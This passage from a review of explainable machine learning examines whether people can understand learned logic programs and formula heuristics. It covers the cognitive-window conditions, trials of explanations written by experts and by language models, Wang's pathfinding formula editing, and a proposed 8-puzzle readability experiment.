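Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions that a helpful program must meet, which they call a cognitive window. The first limits its length. If people can learn at most n rules, built from m templates with up to j conditions each and p predicates, then the number of programs they can search in their heads is

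B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n).

A program does harm if the set of possible programs it belongs to is larger than this limit. The researchers estimated n from how much of the three-move strategy people could describe, which was about two rules for people recruited online and four for a small group of students. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, the limit is 1,024 programs for the online group and about a million for the students. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out, so it belongs to a set of about 34 billion programs.

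The second condition is that an explanation helps only if running the program in one's head takes less effort than solving the problem with the bare rules of the game. Each symbol a person has to keep in mind adds 1 to the effort, so a board with nine squares counts as 10, including its predicate. The total covers every fact the person works through. Imagining one move, for example, counts as 34. The one-move rule fails this condition because its only instruction is to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway.

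The conditions fit the results, but the researchers estimated n from the same experiment that showed the harm n is meant to explain. An independent test would have to fix n first and then predict which programs do harm. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attributed partly to players' experience.

By the same count, checking the 8-puzzle rule about tile 4 comes to about 30, so a single rule takes little effort to run. The full program's 74 rules are a bigger problem, although the limit of two to four rules applies to people working from memory, and an inspector can keep the rules in view.

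People can choose the right moves without being able to describe the strategy well, so asking for a description can't replace testing them. Nobody in the island study described the three-move strategy well, but students who had seen explanations chose the right move in 74% of the positions they were asked to describe.

### Teaching order and machine-written explanations

Later trials found less benefit from explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale. Some first learned to merge two sorted rows, a step in the merge sort algorithm, and others started with sorting. Half of each group saw explanations of merging, derived from a learned logic program. The analysis covered 79 of the 124 participants.

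People who learned merging first scored higher on sorting (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task, but they may have changed people's methods. In the group that received explanations and learned merging first, 7 of 20 people used something like quicksort during training, and 13 did in the test. The researchers looked at several methods in each group and reported the most distinct changes, so this result needs confirmation.

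*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-made explanations with ones written by language models. Participants had to choose the best first test for finding a fault in a circuit. A test that splits eight possible faults into four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them into one and seven yields 0.54 bits. Participants then worked on similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists.

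Of the 144 people analysed, 40 received no explanations, 62 received machine-written ones and 42 received short ones written by experts. The planned tests found no effect in any of the three settings. In a later analysis of the 56 people with the best first answers, the short expert explanations helped with circuits, but the machine-written ones did not. Language models had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier studies, so their ratings did not predict what people would learn. Newer models might write better explanations, but only another trial with people could show that.

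### Editing a formula as a test

None of these experiments asked people to read a heuristic that estimates a cost-to-go, and Panta and colleagues did not test whether people could understand their program. The nearest case is Wang's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Explaining and Improving Formula-Represented Heuristic Functions in Grid Pathfinding*, which treats a person's ability to improve a formula as evidence that the person understands it.

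Wang's tool splits a formula into simpler ones and colours the part of the map where each applies. The formula Δy + 44.9 · max(Δx, Δy), for instance, becomes Δy + 44.9Δx where Δx is larger and 45.9Δy elsewhere. The tool also shows the states that A* expands. If many of them lie in one region, the user can raise the values there, for example by replacing Δx with 2Δx. After each improvement, the tool shows the problem on which the new formula does worst.

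The table gives the speed-up before and after editing. The speed-up is the number of expansions with a weighted Manhattan distance divided by the number with the formula. Wang edited each formula on a reduced version of the map and then tested it separately.

| Map | Speed-up on the reduced map | Speed-up in the separate test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brc202d | 1.457 → 1.509 | 3.843 → 4.191 |
| den000d | 1.736 → 1.761 | 5.268 → 4.073 |
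| den501d | 1.326 → 1.386 | 3.821 → 3.895 |
| lak505d | 1.54 → 1.71 | 3.894 → 3.232 |
| ost000a | 1.67 → 1.88 | 3.665 → 3.792 |

All five formulas improved on the reduced maps, but two got worse in the separate test. Someone can correctly identify a fault in a formula and still make the search slower by removing it. The formula for den501d contains the term y − 8.3, which makes the heuristic ignore vertical distance in the top rows. Replacing this term with y lowered the speed-up on the reduced map from 1.363 to 1.330. The speed-up rose above its original value only after a further change.

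Wang carried out the case studies, so they provide little evidence of whether other readers would understand the formulas. Improving a formula also doesn't require understanding it, since a genetic algorithm in another case study raised a formula's speed-up from 1.569 to 1.602 by adding Δx. The evidence would be more convincing if people could predict which edits would help before seeing any results.

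Wang also had one language model explain a formula and another instance rebuild it from the explanation. The rebuilt formulas were almost always variants of the Manhattan distance or of max(Δx, Δy). The same exercise would work with two people and would show whether an explanation has enough detail to reproduce the heuristic.

### A test for a cost-to-go program

An experiment on the 8-puzzle could test readability directly, using about 80 programming students split at random into two equal groups. The heuristic would consist of twelve of the printed rules with corrected bounds, and its value would be the largest bound of any rule that fires. The bounds would need correcting because the original rules contain so many errors that an error planted for the test would not stand out.

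1. **Study.** Both groups spend 20 minutes on 24 states and their heuristic values. One group also gets the rules and a definition of every predicate.
2. **Prediction.** Everyone predicts the values of 16 new states, eight with the study material in view and eight without it. In most of these states, the heuristic differs from both the true cost and the number of misplaced tiles, so that knowing the puzzle is not enough.
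3. **Error-finding.** Everyone gets six versions of the heuristic, three of which have a planted error. The control group sees only states and values, including at least one overestimate for each faulty version. Participants either answer "no error" or construct a state whose value is too high.

For example, the state 6, 3, 2 / blank, 1, 5 / 7, 4, 8 has tile 4 out of place, which gives a bound of 2, and tile 6 in the top row, which gives a bound of 7. If no other rule gives more, the correct prediction is 7. A planted error might raise the bound for a misplaced tile 8 from 4 to 6. The state 1, 2, 5 / 3, 4, 8 / 6, 7, blank would expose this error, because tile 8 is misplaced but the goal is only four moves away.

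The prediction score is the share of exact answers. In the error task, participants earn a point for a valid counterexample or a correct "no error", and a program checks the counterexamples against the table of true costs. A participant who always answered "no error" would earn half the points, so the researchers should report results for faulty and correct versions separately. They should also decide in advance whom to exclude, since the island and sorting studies excluded about a third of their participants.

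Suppose the rules count as readable only if they raise the prediction score by at least 20 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, similar to that in the chemistry experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 13 points either way. A lead of less than 7 points would rule out a gain of 20 and so count against readability. A lead of 10 points would leave the question open.

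The error task could give a different result from the prediction task. If the group with the rules predicts well but finds no more errors than the control group, people can follow the rules but can't use them to find errors. A second round with all 74 rules would test whether any advantage remains when the program is that long. Even a good result in that round would not show that people can understand the programs with about 1,100 rules.

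### What if experts use tools?

Students working unaided are arguably the wrong people to test, because an expert auditing a heuristic would run it on thousands of states and have a solver look for counterexamples. Experience also matters. In a pilot for the family-tree experiment, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong Prolog background answered every question correctly, including those about ancestors.

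The objection is right about who should take part, but it doesn't show that readable rules help experts. If a tool can find overestimates without anyone reading the heuristic, the rules may add little. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of experts the same tools and heuristic but showing the rules to only one group. After an hour, the researchers would count the remaining overestimates and the states A* expands. The puzzle should be too large for a table of true costs, because such a table would make overestimates trivial to find.

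Tools also change what people need to understand. A solver checks only the property it is given, and its answer depends on the definitions in the background file. An expert who never reads the learned rules still has to know whether `is_distinct` works in both directions and whether the blank counts as a tile. A team that relies on tools should therefore plant errors in the property and the background file too, and see whether its experts notice them.
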